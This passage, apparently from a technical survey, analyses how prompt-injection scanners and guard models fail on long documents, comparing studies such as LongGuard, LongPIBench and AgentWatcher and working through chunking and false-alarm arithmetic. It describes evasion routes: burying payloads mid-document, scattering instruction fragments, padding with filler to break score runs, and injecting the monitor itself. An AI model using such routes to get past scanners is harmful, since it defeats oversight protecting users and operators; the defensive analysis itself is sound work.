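A scanner with a long enough context window could read the whole 10,000-token report, or all three supplier emails, in one pass. No boundary would cut an instruction in two, and all the pieces of a scattered instruction would be in the same input. Google's service can fit the report, and so can the large language models that some operators use as judges.

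The scanner must still detect the instruction, which may be a few dozen tokens among thousands. If the instruction is in pieces, the scanner must also interpret them together. Researchers have tested quite thoroughly whether scanners find short, unbroken samples in long texts, but have hardly tested whether scanners connect scattered pieces.

### Finding a short sample in a long text

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured how detection changes with input length. They took about 15,200 texts, each labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one in neutral Wikipedia text, at the start, the end or one of three points in between, to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They then ran 13 guard models that look for harmful content, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations.

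Recall, the share of unsafe texts that a guard flags, fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. A selection:

| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Harmless texts flagged at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 22.2% |
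| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 4.8% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 43.1% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B held up best as texts got longer, but it also flagged a fifth of the harmless texts at every length. At the greatest length, the guards caught about 23% of unsafe texts and flagged about 12% of harmless ones, averaged over all 15 configurations, so a flag had become weak evidence that a text was unsafe.

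WildGuard's last row looks odd because the model gave no readable verdict on 40% of the longest inputs, and the researchers counted each of those as an error. An application could instead treat a missing verdict as a failed scan and hold the text back.

The sample's position also affected recall for unsafe prompts, which at 16,384 words was 31 points higher at the start or end than at one of the three positions in between. An attacker who controls a whole document would therefore put the payload in the middle.

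The type of filler made less difference. In a smaller test on six of the guards, recall fell by 41 points with chat transcripts as filler, 35 with code and 33 with Chinese text.

### Separating dilution from length

In a longer text, an unsafe sample makes up a smaller share of the input, but the guard also has more text to process, which could cause errors by itself. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of inputs by repeating each unsafe sample until it filled the required length. These inputs are just as long but contain no harmless text to dilute the sample.

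| What fills the input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| The unsafe sample, repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

About a third of the fall remained even without dilution. The researchers attributed this to length-related effects such as the limits of the guards' context windows. If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for the other two thirds.

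This control may make the guards look better than they are, because the researchers repeated only unsafe samples. A guard that flags any highly repetitive text would have scored well without recognising the content. ProtectAI v2's perfect record on placeholder filler in Zhou's study raised the same doubt.

Recall also fell as the unsafe prompt's share of the input shrank. It was 73.7% for prompts that made up at least half of the input and 31.7% for those that made up less than 0.5%. The smallest shares mostly occur in the longest inputs, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of share from the effect of length. In the running example, the 40-token blog instruction makes up 0.4% of the report, so it would fall in the lowest group. *PISanitizer* (2025) also attributes the difficulty of detecting injections in long contexts to their small share of the text.

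### How filler weakens the verdict

A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. In each head, a token draws information from the tokens it can see, in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. The guards in this analysis produce their verdict at the last token of the input. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much of that token's attention goes to a stretch of text *S*:

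*A*(*S*) = average over all layers and heads of Σ<sub>*j* in *S*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *a*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight that the last token gives to token *j*. The result, called the attention mass, is a share between 0 and 1. Since the total is fixed, attention to filler leaves less for everything else.

Suppose an attention head scores each of the 40 tokens in the blog instruction 4 points higher than every other token. The head converts these scores into weights, and a 4-point lead gives a token about 55 times the weight. The instruction then receives 82% of the head's attention in a 512-token chunk but only 18% in the 10,000-token report, even though its tokens have the same 4-point lead in both.

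In the six guards the researchers examined, the attention mass on the unsafe sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The input grew 128-fold, so the guards still gave the sample far more weight than its share of the words. When the sample filled the whole input, its attention mass rose with length.

The guards' verdicts weakened along with their attention. A guard flags a text when its score for "unsafe" exceeds its score for "safe". With neutral filler, the gap between these scores shrank in all six guards, and in several, many samples switched to "safe". The scores showed no general shift towards "safe" when the filler was replaced by the repeated sample.

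Across 48 combinations of guard and length, attention, score gap and recall were positively correlated even after the researchers controlled for length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and the score gap, and 0.83 between the score gap and recall.

A correlation can have other causes, so the researchers also hid parts of the input from the guards. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, hiding all the filler raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Hiding the unsafe sample instead, and leaving an equal amount of filler, lowered recall to 24.0%. Because the guards still flagged about a quarter of the inputs with the unsafe sample hidden, they may have flagged some of the original 47.8% without detecting the unsafe sample.

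### Two repairs

Chen and colleagues tested two remedies that need no retraining. One splits the text into non-overlapping chunks of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if the guard flags any chunk, which is the max rule applied to yes-or-no verdicts.

The other method, attention-head sharpening, leaves the text whole and changes the guard. The guard relies heavily on a few heads to find unsafe text, and the top 5% held between 28% and 52% of all the attention on the sample. The researchers selected the heads that most consistently gave the sample more attention than the filler, and divided their raw scores by a number below 1 before turning them into weights. In the invented example, dividing by 0.5 turns the 4-point advantage into 8 points, and the instruction's share of the attention in the full report rises from 18% to 92%. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals, so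 a customer of a hosted scanner can't do it.

A lookup table set the chunk length or the degree of sharpening based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. The guard first scanned the whole text without splitting or sharpening, and either remedy could change the verdict only if that scan found nothing. The splitting results therefore measure a whole-text scan followed by a chunked scan.

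The researchers averaged scores over five test sets, using F1 for three of them and recall for the two that contained only attacks:

| Method | Average score of six guards | Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 61.8 | 1 |
| With splitting | 83.6 | 2.9 |
| With sharpening | 74.3 | 1.8 |

Splitting raised scores by 21.8 points and sharpening raised them by 12.6, though splitting also increased false alarms more than sharpening did. The guards with the lowest unaided scores improved most. Splitting added 40 points for NVIDIA's NemotronGuardV3 and nothing for PolyGuard. On inputs of 256 words, where there was little dilution to remove, splitting did not beat the unaided guard at any chunk length.

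These gains may not carry over to prompt injection. Most of the samples have harmful content, so a guard can often recognise them by their subject. That would not work for the blog instruction.

Each sample was also either in one piece or repeated throughout the text. Splitting caught every attack in one test set, but that set consists of long prompts with many examples of harmful exchanges, so almost any chunk contains something to flag. These results don't measure how well splitting works against an instruction whose pieces look harmless alone.

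### Dilution and separation pull in opposite directions

Shorter chunks make an unbroken instruction stand out, but they also keep distant pieces apart. A single long pass keeps the pieces together but surrounds them with more filler. For a 40-token instruction in the 10,000-token report, the figures are:

| | Instruction in one place | Three pieces far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 512-token chunks | Whole instruction, 7.8% of its chunk | One piece per chunk, about 2.6% of it |
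| One 10,000-token pass | Whole instruction, 0.4% of the text | All three pieces, 0.4% of the text in total |

Every choice of window length involves a tradeoff. Doubling the length lets a window hold pieces of an instruction that are twice as far apart, but halves the instruction's share of a full window.

An operator can scan the text both in chunks and as a whole, and flag it if either scan does, as the lookup table in LongGuard did. This works well for unbroken instructions, but a scattered instruction can still pass if its pieces look harmless in their chunks and are too diluted by the surrounding text in the whole-context scan.

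When given the full log, Azarafrooz's judge missed six attacks that it had caught from single sessions. One of Sheta's detectors also caught fewer attacks as it read more of the conversation.

### Injection detectors on long documents

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested detectors built for prompt injection on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The tasks were reviewing a paper, screening a résumé, reviewing code and summarising an email thread, with 100 synthetic documents for each. The injections were unbroken and posed as messages from someone in authority, such as a hiring manager. The ranges below cover the four tasks:

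| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's DeBERTa detector | 0% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |

Long documents made some detectors miss attacks and several others flag nearly everything. Known-answer detection shows how the false alarms can happen. It gives a language model a test instruction along with the document, and reports an injection if the model doesn't follow the instruction. A long harmless document may make the model fail the test.

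The misses have more than one possible cause. ProtectAI v2's window holds only 512 tokens, so a DeBERTa detector of that kind could have missed every injection through truncation alone. Liu and colleagues say dilution and position are both plausible reasons why defences weaken in longer texts, but that they cannot separate the two effects with their tests.

The surrounding text did not protect the main models in the same way. Averaged over the four tasks, the same type of injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 61% of cases. Without any injection, the model gave the attacker's preferred answer in 8% of cases. An instruction can evidently change what the main model does even when it is too small a part of the document for many detectors to find.

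### Language models as whole-context scanners

Large language models read long texts better than small classifiers do, and an operator can tell them what to look for. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, compared several such scanners on six sets of long texts, including government reports, news articles and code. The injections were mostly under 30 tokens and unbroken. A direct attack contained only the instruction, while a combined attack added several known tricks to it. The figures are averages of the six sets and show how often the attack succeeded against the main model, Qwen-3-4B:

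| Defence | Direct attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 57.7% |
| PromptArmor | 38.0% | 54.8% |
| Prompt Guard | 34.5% | 44.5% |
| PIGuard | 30.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| AgentWatcher's monitor, reading the whole context | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| AgentWatcher's monitor, reading selected passages | 3.0% | 0.3% |

PromptArmor also relies on a language model but hardly helped, so using a language model is not enough. The two defences that worked best have a model reason about the text under a written policy. AgentWatcher's monitor, a model of only 4 billion parameters, works through ten rules on what counts as an injection. It stopped most attacks without reducing the main model's performance on ordinary tasks. DataSentinel also stopped most attacks, but it blocked so much harmless text that success on one retrieval task fell from 100% to 8%.

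The last two rows test AgentWatcher's central idea, which is to shorten the text before judging it. A language model compares the agent's proposed action with everything the agent has read and finds the three places that received the most attention. The monitor then reads about 210 tokens from each place, joined together.

Reading only the selected text worked only slightly better than reading everything, so dilution was a minor problem for this monitor at these lengths. The selection could also bring distant pieces of a split instruction together in one short input, but Wang and colleagues tested only unbroken injections. This would fail if an attacker used more pieces than the selection can hold, or if the attention fell on other text.

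Each AgentWatcher check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, so checking twenty actions in sequence would take nearly three minutes. The researchers suggest running it only before risky actions, such as sending money or executing commands. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* recommends lighter general-purpose models for live use and has them follow fixed steps, including breaking down the text's intent and reviewing their own answer.

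AgentWatcher's monitor reads the agent's proposed action as well as the context, and *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to do so. The study tested seven agent models and found that with reasoning, the outcome is less settled at the point when the agent reads an injection, because the agent makes part of the decision afterwards. A scanner that sees only the context can still detect the injection, but it can't fully predict whether the agent will obey.

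A single verdict on a long text can also be unreliable because the text may contain many instructions, most of them legitimate. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) warns that such verdicts are often inconsistent. Its method first lists every instruction in the context, then checks each one against the system prompt. This helps with an unbroken injection among ordinary requests, but it can again separate the parts of a split payload. The supplier email's request to deal with anything left open would be on the list, but the sentence about a security breach might not be, because it contains no instruction.

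### Recognising an instruction in pieces

Fu and colleagues found that a model can miss the aim of a request even when every piece is in its context. In 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-20b's safety ratio was 99% for whole requests but only 40% for requests split into four pieces. OpenAI built GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, the steadiest guard in LongGuard, on the same model, so its good results on unbroken samples don't show that it would recognise scattered ones.

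A scanner does have an advantage over the models in those tests. Its prompt asks whether the text is an attack, whereas Fu's prompt asked for a description of a procedure. Two further results suggest what better recognition might cost:

- **More reasoning.** Raising GPT-oss-120b's reasoning effort from medium to high lifted its average safety ratio on fragmented requests from 64.6% to 80.4%, but more than doubled the length of the reasoning.
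- **Safety training.** One method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's safety ratio on fragmented requests from 34.2% to 82.3%. But the model then refused 41.2% of harmless prompts in a standard test, up from 1.6%. A scanner with a false-positive rate like that would be unusable.

Fu's data also give a rough idea of how often joint reading is necessary. An independent model checked 300 fragmented requests and found that 161 had a safety-relevant cue in at least one fragment, which a scanner reading each fragment separately could have noticed. For the other 139, the scanner would probably have had to read the fragments together.

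Gemini 3 Pro's perfect score in Zhou's recognition check is the best sign that a strong model could do this. But every prompt in that check was malicious, so it didn't measure false positives, and a model that treated any oddly arranged text as malicious would have scored just as well.

None of these studies tests a whole-context scanner on an indirect injection split into pieces. The fragments that Lee and colleagues used against agents would suit such a test. Researchers could scan documents containing those fragments both in chunks and in one pass, and do the same with harmless documents whose facts also have to be combined.

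### Injecting the scanner

A language model used as a scanner has the same weakness as the model it protects, because the attacker's text is part of its prompt. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes attacks in which an automated search finds text that steers a judge towards the attacker's chosen verdict, wherever the text appears among the answers being judged. It also reports that some superficial inputs with no real reasoning reliably win a judge's approval.

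On the code dataset, the plain direct attack succeeded against AgentWatcher in 3% of cases. Wang and colleagues also tried attacks with handwritten messages to the monitor, which succeeded in 3% to 9% of cases, and attacks from an automated search, which succeeded in 6% to 8%. They attribute the monitor's resistance to markers in its prompt that show where the untrusted text begins and ends, but warn that stronger adaptive attacks remain a serious problem.

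The handwritten messages meant for the monitor also made the attack less effective. Without any defence, the plain attack succeeded in 32% of cases, but only in 21% to 28% with those messages added.

A message that fools the scanner could do more damage in a single long pass than in chunked scanning. Under the max rule, fooling the scanner in one chunk can't lower another chunk's score, so the attacker needs a successful message in every chunk that would otherwise be flagged. In a single pass, one such message can get the entire document past the scanner.

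## What do smaller chunks and more scans cost?

Under the max rule, an attacker has to get every chunk past the scanner, but one mistakenly high score is enough to flag a harmless document. Smaller chunks and more overlap create more chances for that error, and overlap also adds computation.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the scanner flags a share *p* of harmless chunks, and a mistake on one chunk doesn't affect the odds of a mistake on another. The scanner then passes all *N* chunks of a harmless document with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the false-positive rate for the document is:

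1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

To keep the document's rate at a chosen level *α*, the operator needs a rate per chunk of:

1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>

For the 10,000-token report, the two formulas give:

| Chunk length and stride | Chunks | Document's rate if each chunk's is 1% | Rate per chunk that keeps the document's at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 768 | 13 | 12% | 0.077% |
| 512 and 512 | 20 | 18% | 0.050% |
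| 512 and 256 | 39 | 32% | 0.026% |
| 128 and 64 | 156 | 79% | 0.006% |

A rate of 0.026% is one false alarm in about 3,900 chunks. With a looser limit of 1% per chunk, a company that processes 1,000 harmless reports a day, each split into 39 chunks, would get false alarms on about 324 of them. An agent that reads three such reports for one task would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm.

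Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, measured this growth. Their detector, DeFuse, looks for planted instructions that stay dormant until a later cue, such as the user saying thanks. It scores windows of 15 words with a stride of five and applies the max rule. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged these shares of harmless text from an email archive:

| Words | Windows | Harmless texts flagged |
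|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% |

Between 100 and 1,000 words, the results fit the first formula with a *p* of about 2%. The true share of flagged windows is probably higher, because neighbouring windows overlap by ten words and one odd phrase can get several of them flagged.

### When mistakes cluster

Chunks from one document usually have the same author, subject and format, so a scanner that misclassifies one is more likely to misclassify the others. Suppose it flags 25% of the chunks in 4% of harmless documents and none in the rest. The average rate is still 1% per chunk. If each document has 39 chunks, the scanner flags about 4% of harmless documents, compared with 32% if its mistakes were independent.

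The operator gets fewer false alarms overall, but the scanner blocks nearly every document of the kinds that tend to trigger them. Security writing is one such kind because it often quotes attacks. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports that the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless security-related documents. Liu found that the same model flagged only 0.3% of ordinary README files, business emails and web pages. A security team could therefore find the scanner unusable even though its average false-positive rate is low.

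False alarms also grew slowly with the number of chunks when Chen and colleagues split long texts for guards that look for harmful content. With chunks of 512 words, six guards flagged an average of 14.2% of harmless texts that made one chunk and 34.9% of those that made 64. If mistakes on different chunks had been independent, the rate at 64 chunks would have been nearly 100%.

Two other factors may explain the slow growth in false positives better than clustering does. The researchers had removed any filler that a set of guards flagged, so the added chunks were unusually unlikely to cause false positives. The average also combines guards with very different false-positive rates, which makes the growth look slower.

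In their data, shorter chunks also caused more false alarms when the number of chunks was the same. With 64 chunks, the guards flagged 34.9% of harmless texts at 512 words per chunk, 39.1% at 256 and 44.3% at 64. A short fragment may leave out the context that makes a phrase harmless. For texts of 32,768 words, going from 512-word to 64-word chunks raised the rate from 34.9% to 75.5%.

### Setting a threshold for long documents

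An operator could use the second formula to choose a threshold for single chunks, but a false alarm rate of 0.026% is hard to measure because a test on 3,900 harmless chunks would produce only one false alarm on average. The formula also doesn't account for clustering, so it may give a stricter threshold than necessary.

It's easier to set the threshold on whole documents. The operator scans a large set of harmless ones, records the highest chunk score for each, and picks a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. The result takes clustering into account, but it holds only for documents of similar length and type. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% on one company's emails, then used it unchanged on other collections:

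| Harmless text | Median words | Windows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from the same company | 200 | 38 | 5.8% |
| Web pages | 212 | 40 | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia articles | 979 | 193 | 46.0% |
| Government reports | 6,690 | 1,335 | 83.9% |

The researchers attribute the increase to the number of windows rather than the type of text. This explanation fits the government reports, for which the first formula predicts about 88%. It fits the web pages less well, because they were about as long as the emails but set off three times as many alarms. A few very long pages could be responsible, but the type of text probably matters too. An operator who handles both emails and long reports should therefore set a threshold for each.

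A higher threshold also misses more attacks, and how many depends on the detector. With the right threshold, DeFuse could have caught 96.8% of attacks in 2,000-word documents without flagging any of the 500 harmless documents. On an agent's tool outputs, the researchers couldn't find a threshold that met their target of 1% false alarms, because 4.5% of harmless outputs scored almost exactly 1. The stricter threshold they used instead flagged 0.1% of harmless outputs and let 25.8% of attacks succeed. Allowing 5% false alarms cut the share of successful attacks to 3.0%.

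In Liu's tests on AgentDojo, PIGuard caught 73.1% of injected tool outputs at its default threshold, but it also flagged 20.0% of harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the injected outputs.

### Segment size in LongPIBench

Liu and colleagues ran nine detectors on LongPIBench's long documents, and four of them each gave the same verdict on every synthetic document. Protect AI's detector and one based on text embeddings passed them all, while known-answer detection and a DistilBERT classifier flagged them all.

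Prompt Guard 2, which caught nearly every injection, flagged nearly as many real harmless documents as synthetic ones:

| Task | Synthetic attacks missed | Harmless synthetic documents flagged | Harmless real documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0% | 75% | 68% |
| Résumé screening | 0% | 41% | 49% |
| Email summary | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Code review | 5% | 73% | 46% |

Each synthetic figure comes from 100 documents, so it could be off by up to about ten points. Even so, an alarm on an email thread is very weak evidence of an injection if the scanner also flags 95% of harmless threads.

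To see whether splitting would help, the researchers divided each document into segments and applied the max rule. For most detectors, smaller segments reduced misses but raised false alarms, and no size gave a good balance.

The researchers don't say whether they chose a new threshold for each segment size. If they kept the same one, smaller segments would raise false alarms even for a detector that separates attacks from harmless text well. DeFuse flagged every harmless 2,000-word document at a threshold of 0.5, although a higher threshold would have separated nearly all the attacks from them. The LongPIBench result suggests that changing the segment size alone won't solve the problem, but a new threshold for each size might still work.

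Another test in the study shows why an operator might still want short chunks. Liu and colleagues kept the paper, attack and model the same and varied only how much of the paper surrounded the injection. They measured how often the attack succeeded against the main model:

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
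| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

MetaSecAlign is a language model further trained to ignore injected instructions. PromptLocate is designed to find and remove the injected passage after another detector, DataSentinel, flags an injection. Both defenses became much less effective as the surrounding text grew, while the undefended model was vulnerable at every length.

The test doesn't show how quickly a scanner's misses increase with length, because neither defence is a scanner. PromptLocate comes closest, but DataSentinel missed none of the injected papers in the main experiment, so PromptLocate's failures probably came from the step that finds and removes the injected passage.

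### False alarms over an agent's task

False alarms add up over a task even when every tool output fits in one chunk. Liu, whose study is separate from LongPIBench despite the shared surname, ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks without any injections. This produced 339 harmless outputs, or about 3.5 per task. A second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and its 675 tasks produced 1,533 outputs. A task counted as stopped if the scanner flagged at least one of its outputs at the default threshold:

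| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

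If PIGuard's mistakes had been independent and every AgentDojo task had the same number of outputs, it would have stopped about 71% of the tasks. The measured share was 59.8%, which suggests that its alarms tended to fall in the same tasks, though some tasks may also have had more outputs than others. An application that drops a flagged output and continues might still complete some of the tasks counted as stopped.

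Longer tasks need much lower false-alarm rates. If a task has 20 outputs and mistakes are independent, Sheltron's 10.6% rate would stop 89% of tasks, and even Prompt Guard 2's 0.6% rate would stop about 11%. Prompt Guard 2's rate is uncertain because it's based on only two false alarms.

Operators can sometimes lower the false-positive rate per output without raising the threshold. On AgentDojo, Liu removed the field names from structured tool outputs so that PIGuard read only the values. PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Both changes are easy to make, but removing field names didn't make PIGuard a good detector for agents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it still caught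 only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections.

### Why Prompt Guard 2's results differ

Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless synthetic documents in LongPIBench but at most 0.6% of harmless tool outputs in Liu's study. The most obvious difference between the two sets of texts is length. Many tool outputs are short records or confirmations, while a long document gives the scanner many more chances to raise a false alarm.

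However, the number of chunks can't easily explain a gap this large. If its mistakes were independent, the scanner would have to flag about 6.7% of chunks to flag 75% of 20-chunk papers. The two sizes of the model flagged 0.1% and 0.3% of the pieces of Liu's ordinary text, which were 80 to 220 words long. Even at a rate of 0.3% and with 100 chunks per document, the scanner would flag only about 26% of documents.

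The subject of the documents doesn't seem to explain it either. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the documentation for the smaller model, the scanner should flag only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Few résumés or email threads do that. Liu's ordinary text also included business emails from the Enron archive. LongPIBench's real email threads came from the same archive, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged every one of those threads.

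That makes the settings a more likely cause. Liu followed Meta's advice to split long inputs and used a threshold of 0.5. Liu and colleagues don't state their threshold or how they gave long documents to models with short windows. If they passed a whole document to the scanner at once, it would have processed far more text than its 512-token window supports, and the scores could be unreliable.

A very low threshold would also produce few misses but many false alarms. In tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 46% of harmless documents, most of them short, at a threshold low enough to catch every attack.

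Truncation is less likely to be the cause. Prompt Guard 2 flagged all the injected résumés but only 41% of the harmless ones, so it must have scanned many of the injections. These two studies don't show how often the scanner would flag long documents when run as Meta recommends. An operator would have to measure that on harmless documents like those the application receives.

### Computation and delay

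If a scanner reads chunks one after another, the delay grows with the number of chunks. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* measured 18 milliseconds per scan for ProtectAI v2, so 39 chunks would take about 0.7 seconds. The delay can be much longer without a graphics card. LangKit's injection detector took 12 milliseconds per sample on a data-centre card and 110 on ten processor cores, so 39 chunks would take about 4.3 seconds on the processor.

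These estimates may be too low, because a full 512-token chunk can take longer to scan than a typical benchmark prompt. The measurements by Szczepaniak and colleagues may also be too low for full chunks, because their documents had a median length of 37 words. In their tests on an Apple M4 Max, Prompt Guard 2 took 30.8 milliseconds per document and PIGuard took 43.2. At those speeds, 39 scans would take 1.2 seconds with Prompt Guard 2 and 1.7 seconds with PIGuard.

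Meta recommends scanning chunks in parallel, which shortens the wait. F5's experimental scanner processes chunks in batches. If 16 chunks fit in a batch, the 10,000-token report takes two batches without overlap and three with half overlap, so the delay rises by about half instead of doubling.

A full batch needs more memory and usually takes longer than a single chunk, so F5 advises operators to test different batch sizes on their own hardware with representative data. Batching doesn't reduce the number of tokens the hardware must process, and on a busy server the extra chunks compete with other requests.

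An application that sends chunks to a hosted scanner in parallel also has to wait for the slowest call. If 1% of calls are slow, independently of one another, a document with 39 chunks has a 32% chance of at least one slow call. The application can stop early when a chunk is flagged, but this saves little in normal use, because the scanner has to check every chunk of a harmless document before passing it.

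The scanner processes roughly the document's length multiplied by *W*/*S*, the chunk length divided by the stride. Overlapping chunks by half therefore doubles the number of tokens processed, whatever the chunk length. The 10,000-token report comes to about 20,000 tokens whether it is split into 39 chunks of 512 or 156 chunks of 128. With the same proportion of overlap, shorter chunks mainly add false alarms for the operator, not computation.

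Chunking also reduces the computation in the attention step. One pass over the whole report makes 100 million comparisons between tokens, while 39 chunks of 512 tokens make about 10 million. The model's other calculations grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so overlap still roughly doubles them.

Language-model guards also process extra tokens because they need instructions with each chunk. This probably helps explain why the combined scan that Chen and colleagues tested processed up to 2.9 times as many tokens as one pass, when reading the text twice would only double the number.

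A very simple classifier makes far more scans practical. DeFuse processed all 398 windows of a 2,000-word document in an average of 9.8 milliseconds on a laptop without a graphics card. At that speed, false alarms limit the number of windows more than computation does.

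## Can evidence from separate chunks be brought back together?

Network security faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Networks carry data in small packets, and an intrusion detector searches them for text that appears in known attacks. An attacker can split that text across two packets, so the detector has to join the packets before inspecting them. It can do this under TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's web and email traffic, because the sender numbers the data to show where each packet's contents belong in the whole.

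Even when packets are numbered, a detector may join them differently from the computer that receives them, as Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham pointed out in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998). If two packets supply different contents for the same position, some operating systems keep the earlier version and others keep the later one. A detector that keeps the wrong version inspects text that the computer never uses. Ptacek and Newsham tested four detectors and found ways past all of them.

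### Text has no sequence numbers

An injection scanner has a harder job, because nothing in a document marks which sentences belong together. A scanner that wanted to be sure of reading the right pieces side by side would have to try every combination. For the 10,000-token report, the numbers are:

| Chunk length and stride | Chunks | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 and 512 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
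| 512 and 256 | 39 | 741 | 9,139 |
| 128 and 64 | 156 | 12,090 | 620,620 |

The 512-token chunks in the table are also too long to combine, since two of them exceed a 512-token window. To fit three pieces into one scan, the application would have to cut the report into 59 pieces of at most 170 tokens, which form 32,509 groups of three. At ProtectAI v2's 18 milliseconds per scan, checking them one after another would take nearly ten minutes. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the groups, a harmless report would produce about 325 false alarms. The defender also doesn't know how many pieces the attacker used.

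Practical methods therefore have to narrow the search, and they can do so only if the pieces differ in some way from ordinary text. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) studies harmful objects that agents assemble from fragments. According to the paper, a monitor that sees only fragments must fail if each one looks harmless and is also statistically indistinguishable from ordinary traffic. Fragments that look harmless may still be distinguishable, for example if they score 0.3 where ordinary text scores 0.02.

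### Adding up weak scores

Under the max rule, twenty chunks that each score 0.32 produce the same overall score as one such chunk. Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that adds up these weak signals.

They first set a background level. They packed 2,000 harmless prompts into long inputs in the same way as their attacks and took the 99th percentile of the scores, which was 0.1093. The rule subtracts this level from the score *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of each chunk and replaces negative results with zero:

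*e*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> − 0.1093)

It then finds every run of at least two neighbouring chunks that score above the background level and adds up the excess in each run. The largest sum becomes the document's score, and the application flags the document if that score is at least 0.5. The researchers require neighbouring chunks because high scores in harmless text tended to occur in isolated chunks, while successful attacks often raised the scores of several neighbours.

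In their example, Prompt Guard 2 86M gave three neighbouring chunks scores of 0.3184, 0.3218 and 0.3157. The max rule uses only the highest score, 0.3218, and passes the prompt. The new rule adds the excesses, 0.2091, 0.2125 and 0.2064, and flags the prompt because they total 0.628.

They demonstrate the rule only on that attack, although several hundred prompts had evaded the same scanner. They report that the background level performed well on 1,000 further harmless inputs, but give no detection rate or false-positive rate for the rule as a whole. They call the rule an initial mitigation and leave open how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

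The arithmetic already shows some ways in which it would fail. The number of neighbouring chunks it needs rises steeply as their scores approach the background level:

| Score of each chunk | Excess | Chunks needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.2507 | 2 |
| 0.32 | 0.2107 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.0907 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 0.0407 | 13 |
| 0.12 | 0.0107 | 47 |
| 0.10 | 0 | No number is enough |

Some of the study's example prompts scored below 0.06 when each chunk held four of their tokens. At the same background level, their excess would be zero no matter how many chunks they filled.

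An attacker can also defeat the rule by leaving a chunk of pure filler between pieces of the instruction, which breaks up every run and reduces the document's score to zero. If each piece is four tokens long, a 40-token instruction would take up 19 chunks instead of ten, or about 9,700 tokens, and would still fit in the example report.

Taken literally, the rule also misses a single chunk that scores 0.99 if its neighbours stay at the background level. An ordinary unsplit injection could produce this pattern, so an operator would have to keep the max rule too and flag a document when either rule is met.

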